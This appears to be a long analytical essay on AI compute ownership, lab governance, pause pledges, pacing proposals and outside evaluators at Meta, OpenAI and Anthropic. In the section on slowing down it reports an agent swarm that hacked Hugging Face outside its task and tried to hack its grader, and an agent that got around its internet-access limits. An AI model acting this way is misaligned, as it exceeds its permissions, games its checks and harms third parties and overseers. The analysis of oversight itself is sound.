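Zuckerberg also promises a "fully private mode" in which even Meta could not see a person's information or give anyone else access to it. He wrote in August that Meta "will build" this, so it was still a plan. He compares it to WhatsApp, but an agent is harder to make private than a messaging service. WhatsApp users' phones encrypt their messages, so the servers that pass them on can't read them. An agent has to read a message to answer it. To keep the message private, the agent must run either on the user's own device, which only small models can do, or inside sealed hardware in a data centre that even the data centre's owner can't look into. Meta already uses hardware of this kind for some AI features in WhatsApp, so the promise is plausible, though users would need outside experts to confirm that the seal works.

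OpenAI and Anthropic rely on being able to inspect how people use their models. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is introducing a system that would automatically check business customers' conversations inside the customers' own infrastructure, so that Anthropic would not have to store them. OpenAI lets some developers opt out of data retention, subject to its approval. Individual subscribers, the people Zuckerberg says he is building his agent for, have fewer such choices.

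His private mode also conflicts with his proposal, in the same letter, that labs help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse their systems, because Meta could not identify anyone from conversations it can't read. It could train the agent to refuse dangerous requests, or let software inside the sealed hardware stop a task without reporting it. Neither would prevent a patient attacker from repeatedly rewording the request, and no one at Meta could see the pattern. A private agent with strong abilities would be closer to open weights than anything else that runs on a company's servers. Dissidents would benefit greatly, because no government could order Meta to hand over their conversations. Someone planning an attack would have the same protection, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain what Meta would do about that.

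## Who owns the computing power, and how is it shared out?

An agent can do only as much work as its computing power allows, whether or not it is private. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this limit. Anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, but running the model takes tens of billions of calculations for every word it writes, and a chip in use by one person can't be used by another at the same time.

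Better technology makes each answer cheaper, but computing power stays scarce because people find more for the model to do. In his August letter for Meta, Zuckerberg writes that a person can ask only so many questions a day, but there is no limit to the number of valuable things a superintelligence could invent for them. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in October that the company expected to become more than ten times as efficient in its use of compute within a year, but that its total cost of serving users would still rise, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). Anthropic has the same problem. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion in three months on computers rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than those it books years ahead.

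People with the same model can therefore still be very unequal. This hardly matters when they want a recipe, but it matters a great deal when they are searching for a new drug, because a company that can afford to test a thousand ideas will usually beat a patients' group that can afford to test ten.

### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Chinese companies own just over 5%, the weakness that Amodei's coalition would exploit.

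Meta is therefore one of the owners, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use. Meta (2026) said in its third-quarter results that it would spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects this year. It would spend most of that before it knows what people will pay for its agents. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was slightly negative. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, so advertisers would pay for most of the personal superintelligence, at least at first. PPC Land couldn't find the word "advertising" in Zuckerberg's letter.

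OpenAI's plans are harder to determine because it has not published a prospectus. According to press reports in February 2026, it told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Altman had earlier spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI's main suppliers at the end of 2025 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic had to be more precise when it sold shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. About half the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table lists the five largest contracts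 with fixed or capped amounts. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for the Google figure, which is a later one from Rijo.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Five-year leases, with more capacity starting in 2027 | Only if there is a default |
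| Google | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. The SpaceXAI contract is the most striking, because either side can cancel it. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay Elon Musk's company about $3.1 billion a month for computers it could lose at three months' notice. The other contracts protect Anthropic better, but oblige it to keep paying if demand for Claude falls. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have agreed to buy Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale, so Anthropic will pay for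 some of its computing with money from its own suppliers.

The first section's comparison described a billion people who depended on one company for a free assistant. That company may itself depend on a competitor for the machines that run the assistant. This dependence might be useful to a supplier who wanted to restrain Anthropic, but it also gives a handful of unelected chief executives influence over several AI companies at once. Competition among developers would not remove that influence if they all rented from the same five owners.

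### What an equal share would buy

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, though many of them don't use its AI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard a few years ago. If OpenAI had used all of it for ChatGPT, there would have been the equivalent of one H100 for every 700 of today's weekly users.

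Free users get much less than an equal share of even that. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, they could send it ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. A year later, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for paying ChatGPT customers only. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most $640 million, or about 7% of its compute bill, on free access to Claude in the first half of 2026.

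If the world instead divided compute equally, one gigawatt would give each of 8.2 billion people about 0.12 watts, and ten gigawatts about 1.2 watts. That much electricity is worth very little, as calculated earlier for universal basic compute, but the chips are expensive. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reportedly $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, works out at about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, a person who rented out an equal share of ten gigawatts would earn about $16 a year.

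The table shows how much text that money would buy, not counting charges for the user's input. It uses OpenAI's prices of $50 per million output tokens for Astra and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A thousand tokens are about 750 English words.

| | Share of 1 gigawatt | Share of 10 gigawatts | $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per month | 14 cents | $1.35 | $20 |
| Output from GPT-6 Astra | 2,700 tokens | 27,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
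| Output from GPT-6.1 Sol | 14,000 tokens | 135,000 tokens | 2 million tokens |

With ten gigawatts, everyone could have about 20,000 words a month from the best model, enough for some good advice but not for an agent that runs continuously.

However, the prices include a large margin. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that serves its customers. If OpenAI's margin is similar and people could turn their shares into tokens at cost, ten gigawatts would give each of them about $9 worth a month, nearly half of what the subscriber pays. Matching the full $20 would take about 22 gigawatts, which the factory Altman hoped for, producing a gigawatt a week, could supply in about five months. These rough figures suggest that the industry could give everyone on Earth a decent assistant, but it is much harder to stop some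 people from having thousands of times more computing power than others.

### Meta's auction

Under Zuckerberg's plan, anyone who wants more compute than the free version provides will buy it through "a dynamic auction mechanism". He promises that the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

Suppose Meta has 100 spare hours of agent time one evening. A law firm wants 60 hours and would pay up to $30 for each, a games studio wants 40 and would pay up to $12, and a student wants five and can afford $2. In a common type of auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid, so the firm and the studio each pay $2 an hour and the student gets nothing. Zuckerberg could truthfully say that the winners paid the lowest price possible, since at any lower price the student would also have wanted hours and there would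 not have been enough. He could also say that the hours went where people valued them most, but only if bids measure how much the hours are worth to each bidder. The student may need the help more than the studio does but bid less because she has less money.

An auction does have advantages. At four in the morning, when the law firm is closed, the price may fall to almost nothing and the student can buy all the hours she wants. Big customers wouldn't automatically get the discounts they can negotiate from most suppliers, and their payments could help fund the free version. If Meta instead charged a low fixed price, demand for compute would exceed supply, and Meta would have to ration it by queues or by its own judgement.

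How widely the auction spreads the benefits will depend on choices Zuckerberg doesn't mention. He doesn't say how much compute Meta will reserve for free users, whether companies and individuals will bid against one another, whether there will be a minimum price or a limit on what one buyer can take, or whether Meta's own researchers will have to bid too. The reserve for free users probably matters most. When compute is scarce, Meta could earn more by moving chips from the free version to the auction, although its advertising business also profits from free users.

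If Meta split a gigawatt of computing power equally among the 3.64 billion people who use its apps, each would get about a quarter of a watt. A company that won one megawatt in the auction would have the same amount as 3.6 million free users combined. The benefits would be widely distributed in that billions of people got something, but most of the compute could still go to the highest bidders.

Meta could keep the auction and make it fairer by giving every person the same number of credits to bid with. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has run a similar auction since 2005. Each food bank gets points based on how many poor people live in its area, and bids with them for truckloads of donated food. The points let food banks show what they need most without letting the richest ones take everything. These credits would come close to Altman's universal basic compute, and Meta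 would make much less money this way.

### The hundredfold gain

Equal access to today's compute might not protect anyone if one laboratory learned to use its chips far better than the others. When Zuckerberg warns that a self-improving AI might outweigh everyone else, he assumes that it could get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt.

If a lab with a share *s* of the world's compute becomes *g* times more efficient while nobody else improves, its effective compute is *sg* and everyone else's is 1 − *s*, so it holds *sg*/(*sg* + 1 − *s*) of the total. A lab with 5% of the compute and a hundredfold gain would hold 5/(5 + 0.95), or 84%. With the same gain, any lab with more than about 1% would have more effective compute than the rest of the world combined.

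It makes an enormous difference how much the others improve in the meantime, because only the ratio between the gains counts.

| Everyone else's gain | Effective share of a lab with 5% of compute and a 100-fold gain | Compute the lab needs to outweigh everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | About 1% |
| 10-fold | 34% | About 9% |
| 50-fold | 9.5% | More than a third |
| 100-fold | 5% | More than half |

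Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With that share, OpenAI would get more out of its chips than everyone else combined if it became six to nine times as efficient as they were. It might become dangerous well before that, because its competitors wouldn't combine their chips.

How long a lab keeps such an advantage depends on how fast it improves and how fast others copy it. Epoch AI has estimated that, in the decade to 2023, better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year. At that pace, a lab four months ahead is only about 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals. If AI research sped up enough to produce the hundredfold gain steadily over a year, the same lead would make a lab 4.6 times as efficient, and a lab with 15% of the compute would have about 45% of the total effective compute.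 If the gain took only three months, rivals who needed four months to copy each improvement would have copied nothing by the end, and the same lab would have about 95%.

Nobody knows whether a hundredfold gain is possible, let alone in three months. A lab with 95% of effective compute wouldn't have 95% of all power, because its AI would still need factories, money and people's cooperation, and if the lab rented its machines, their owner might switch them off. But Zuckerberg relies on this example, and it creates a problem for his solution.

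Zuckerberg's solution is for labs and cloud companies to build so much compute that they can stay competitive in self-improvement while giving the "significant majority" to people's own goals. If a lab with 5% of the world's compute kept this promise and gave four-fifths of its chips to users, it would still have 1% of the world's compute for its own research. After a hundredfold gain, that 1% would just outweigh everyone else's compute if the lab kept the gain within its research department. If the lab shared the gain with its users, their agents would have about two-thirds of the world's effective compute, and the lab's research about 17%. People would then direct most of the intelligence, as Zuckerberg wants, but 84% of the world's effective compute would run on the servers of one company, which could later decide to stop sharing it.

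So the balance of power depends on efficiency gains spreading quickly to compute that others control, or on limits to how fast any lab pursues them. Zuckerberg hopes for something like the first. He writes that several labs might achieve self-improvement at around the same time, and he expects rivals to copy innovations within months. But allowing distillation, as he wants to, may not be enough, because it trains a model to imitate another's answers without revealing how the other model produces them with so little compute. Open weights reveal more, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but a lab whose AI did most of the research would have fewer researchers who could leave.

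Zuckerberg rejected the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. Associated Press (2026) reported his reply that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely at its own pace. He added that companies should commit most of their compute to serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement. But in his August letter he had argued that a lab would "inherently fall behind" if it didn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of compute towards improving itself. If that is right, companies would need the coordination he rejected to follow his advice without falling behind.

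### Who gets most of the compute now?

Only Meta has promised users a majority of computing power, and nobody can tell whether it is keeping that promise. Zuckerberg hasn't said whether he means a majority of chips, electricity or money, or how independent companies would verify one another's figures. Epoch AI notes that Meta's AI laboratories don't use all of its compute. Some of the rest presumably runs the systems that choose videos for Instagram and match advertisements to people. If those systems count as serving people, Meta might already have been meeting the promise when it made it.

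Anthropic has published the most about its computing power, and by Zuckerberg's standard it does badly. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it must have decided that research was worth more than some of their business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic expects to need to keep up with its rivals. Rijo quotes a newer warning to investors that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

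However, a large research budget doesn't prove that a company is racing towards self-improvement. The budget also covers safety research, training next year's models and making them cheaper to run. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient. A company that put everything into serving its current users would soon lose some of them. The 27% therefore shows what Anthropic prioritises when compute is short, but not how much of its research would let AI improve itself without people.

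OpenAI has given no comparable figures. In his principles, Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute" as a way to make AI cheap for everybody, but he doesn't say how much of it goes to research. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public but that Altman has ruled out a listing this year, so investors won't see its accounts for some time.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and answering users. But even the categories are uncertain, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, it is debatable whether to count the chips as Anthropic's, since Anthropic may not be able to move them to research.

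Stock market regulation is a better check than any voluntary pledge. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* describes how Securities and Exchange Commission staff can ask a company to explain its accounting and substantiate its claims before it sells shares. Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in October and had filled it in by November. But the law protects investors, who care about costs, and it doesn't require a company to report how many chips it used for AI self-improvement.

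Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between research and customers. Because chips in such a pool can be reassigned quickly, even an accurate annual figure could mislead. A lab that gave its users every chip for nine months and its researchers every chip for the next three could truthfully report that users had received three-quarters of its compute. If self-improvement were fast enough, those three months of research would be sufficient for it.

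## Who could overrule or slow these companies?

A company's own directors could see such a switch as it happened, because they can ask for figures that no regulator requires. They could also dismiss the chief executive who ordered it. Whether they would depends a good deal on who appointed them. Zuckerberg can choose Meta's directors, the directors of OpenAI's parent body choose their own successors, and at Anthropic a trust chooses some directors and the founders choose the rest.

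### Three boards

Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and most other shares carry one, so he has a majority of the votes though he owns a much smaller part of the stock. In his August letter he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". Meta was therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar.

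Zuckerberg didn't have to make this concession, and it may restrain him a little. If the directors found that a model failed the criteria, he could release it only by ignoring or replacing them, which would be embarrassing. But he doesn't say whether they can stop a release. They also review a model only when Meta wants to publish or sell it, so they would never review a powerful model that the lab trained and kept, which is the scenario he calls most dangerous. There is no public record of the directors blocking anything. When Meta delayed Muse for safety reasons, Zuckerberg called this part of the company's "day-to-day work", according to Asianet Newsable.

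Anthropic gives outsiders more power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders' arrangement resembles Zuckerberg's, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of the company's five classes of common stock is for sale. But each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share, so Amodei, unlike Zuckerberg, needs at least three of the others to agree with him.

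The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to appoint directors willing to do it. In early October, before the stock market listing, the trust's appointees weren't a majority of the board. It had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei would have decided any vote that split the trust's three directors from the other three.

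Anthropic has also not published the agreement that governs the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The second judgement may be slightly unfair. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that has to hold products back until they pass tests.

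OpenAI has the strongest formal check. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which since October 2025 has been a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release under the agreement with the California Attorney General. But nearly the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards, so they largely supervise themselves.

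OpenAI's board is the only one of the three that has publicly opposed its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so, and the investors had no vote. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price and could not have done so if the company had collapsed. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

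| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | The Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' share decides the other seats |
| What can they block? | They approve release criteria; their power to stop a release is unclear | Any release, through the Foundation's safety committee | Whatever a board majority can, including the chief executive's plans |
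| Have they used this power? | No public case | They dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back | The trust has appointed directors; no public case of it removing one |

The events of 2023 suggest that a board can dismiss a chief executive only if enough of the staff will keep working without him. Engineers might also side with the board against a chief executive who did something outrageous. However, a threat to leave is effective only as long as the company needs its staff. If Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, the departure of 700 engineers will matter less each year. Amodei has a similar fear about armies, that generals will one day manage without soldiers.

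### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Directors may also approve a change that weakens an earlier promise. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and promised to pause development if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version required the board to approve such changes after consulting the trust, so neither body blocked this one.

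Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. The company also said that tests couldn't yet show clearly when a model had become too dangerous, and that governments had done less about safety than it had hoped. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

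The main reason is partly sound, because a pause by the most careful company could leave the least careful in front. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the exception applies in the situation where the pledge would have been needed. A company that is far ahead can wait without falling behind. If two companies with this policy were level, and both thought their next model might be catastrophic, neither would have promised to stop. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have similarly allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

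Anthropic has since taken the same approach to slowing down. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest has to happen across the industry. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This promise is broader than the one Anthropic dropped, but much vaguer, since he doesn't say what would convince him.

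### The Pentagon dispute

In the same week that it gave up the pledge, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its Pentagon contract, which ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without any human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they didn't intend to do either, but that a supplier shouldn't decide what the military may do. On 26 February Amodei rejected the demand. The next day Trump and Hegseth imposed the federal ban and the supply chain risk label mentioned earlier. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

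Within hours, Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement respected OpenAI's own objections to domestic mass surveillance and to weapons without human responsibility, but OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use wording that Anthropic refused. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic. Anthropic sued the government. In March a federal judge in California suspended the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law.

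One can see Anthropic as a company resisting an overbearing state. If the Pentagon disliked its terms, it could have just bought from another company, as it promptly did. But it also used a measure meant for saboteurs, which might have frightened away Anthropic's other customers. The word "lawful" was not very reassuring either, because if Amodei is right about the gaps in existing law, a government could keep its promise to obey the law and still do what he feared.

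One can also see this as a private firm, run by the unelected Amodei, overriding Trump's elected government. If every supplier wrote its own policy into its contracts, the rules for using force would depend on which company the Pentagon dealt with. People who agree with Amodei about surveillance might object to a chief executive with worse views, for example one who refused to help defend Taiwan because he sold a lot of products in China.

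I think the first view fits the events of February better, mainly because the Pentagon had other suppliers. When a buyer has other suppliers, a company that turns down a contract is exercising an ordinary freedom. If Anthropic had been far ahead of everyone else, its refusal would have amounted to a veto over national policy. Even then, it would have been better for Congress to decide the question than for Hegseth to punish the company. The other suppliers also limited what Anthropic achieved, because its refusal doesn't protect anyone from surveillance with another company's model. That protection would require a law that applied to every supplier.

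The government also showed in June, through export controls, that it can switch off a model. Fortune (2026) described the administration as restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems with few rules and little transparency. So the American government can already overrule at least one of these companies, but nobody can predict when or why it will do so.

### A call for everyone to slow down

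In July 2026, employees of several leading labs published an open letter asking for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune, they wanted ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, and thought these would need international coordination. OpenAI responded sympathetically, saying in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI might one day accelerate development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate" of progress.

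The question had become more urgent earlier that month, when a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it then stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

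These pauses show that a lab can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But they came after incidents, and the companies responsible decided for themselves how long to stop. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after announcing the September pause.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed something more systematic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was beginning. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

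He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023, when many others asked for one, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers would have learned little from the extra time, and he compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

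Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
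3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first of Amodei's three steps. He wrote that pacing AI development wouldn't mean halting training, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wanted the chip restrictions in his plan for a coalition of democracies.

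Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that Altman and Musk had endorsed the general idea rather than the whole plan. Hassabis has described his own plan in interviews. He would like an international research centre modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a body in which countries decide how to use the most advanced systems. That would give people outside the companies more power than Amodei's plan does, but governments would need to cooperate, and Trump refused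 to slow down at all.

### Why Zuckerberg wouldn't join

On 15 September Zuckerberg replied that each lab should set its own pace. He relied partly on his earlier argument that people won't use misaligned agents, and added that labs "face significant liability" if their models cause harm. In a remark that seems aimed at Amodei, he said Meta had delayed Muse without calling for everyone else to do so first.

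This last point has some force against a company that had just made its own promises depend on its competitors. But his argument from liability works best for moderate harms. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, a court can order the company to repay the money. If a model helped to cause $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.5 trillion couldn't pay for most of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. A model that its users liked very much could also help to cause a plague that harmed other people.

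Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei about outside evaluators. He called them industry best practice, said that Meta's AI laboratory already used them in several areas, and wanted a larger and more diverse group of them. Microsoft's chief executive also favours them, according to Asianet Newsable. However, Zuckerberg did not match Amodei's commitment to let evaluators work throughout the company.

### Would an agreed pace protect the leaders?

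Amodei admits some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is an obvious obstacle, because customers usually suffer when competitors agree to do less. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up, so the two companies most in favour of an agreed pace may also have the most to gain from it. In China, according to Alberto, the *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

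An agreement that slowed every company equally would protect the leaders, while a ceiling on ability would help the companies behind them. If Meta were four months behind OpenAI and every company had to advance at half its normal speed, Meta would need eight months to reach OpenAI's present level. The gap in ability would stay the same, but OpenAI's lead in time would double. Under a ceiling, nobody could train a model above a certain level of ability until it passed safety tests, but companies below that level could continue at full speed. If OpenAI had to wait at the ceiling for six months, Meta would catch up, and so would several Chinese companies.

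A ceiling would also help prevent the hundredfold gain by a single lab that Zuckerberg fears. He has a strong reason to want one if he thinks others would follow it, and Meta would probably lose less by obeying it than the leading labs would.

Musk described a worse version, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The labs would then keep improving their internal models, and everyone else would fall further behind. This would reduce misuse by criminals for a while, but it would not stop companies from losing control of their own systems, and it would concentrate power more than having no agreement. A useful agreement would need to limit training and internal use as well as releases, but training and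 internal use are much harder for outsiders to observe.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

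The accord's signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). Zuckerberg had written almost the same thing two weeks before, and he welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so Amodei got a weaker version of his first step and hardly any of the second. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

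The accord may still be useful. Meta and xAI had not promised to accept outside evaluators throughout their companies, and now they have to explain themselves if they don't accept them. The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense later. But the companies choose their own evaluators, and at Meta a committee of directors, whom Zuckerberg elects, will oversee the process.

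### What the evaluators found

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but are not allowed to see customers' data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted information.

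Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more control over what evaluators could publish, so METR seems to have bargained well. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best access falls short of what Amodei promised, because the labs have valuable secrets to protect.

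METR had already been studying Anthropic under a separate arrangement that showed how much such access can reveal. Its researchers examined internal data and interviewed employees for 11 weeks, until late October. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of anything that would stop it.

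Weaker evidence comes from informal polls and interviews, in which employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The doubling is more credible because it was estimated from test scores rather than from people's judgements of their own productivity.

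METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Investors had learned from the prospectus only that this might happen soon. The outsiders were therefore useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for inviting people who might embarrass it shortly before a stock market listing.

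Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions, saying that explaining the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it will apply to almost anything evaluators discover about how AI improves itself. So the public will have to trust METR, whose access depends on Anthropic's permission.

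Any speed limit would also be hard to enforce. Even with exceptional access, METR could say only that the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8. If a treaty or law had capped companies at twice their 2025 rate, inspectors could not have told whether Anthropic was complying. It might be more practical to limit something easier to count, such as the compute that AI systems may use to run experiments without human approval.

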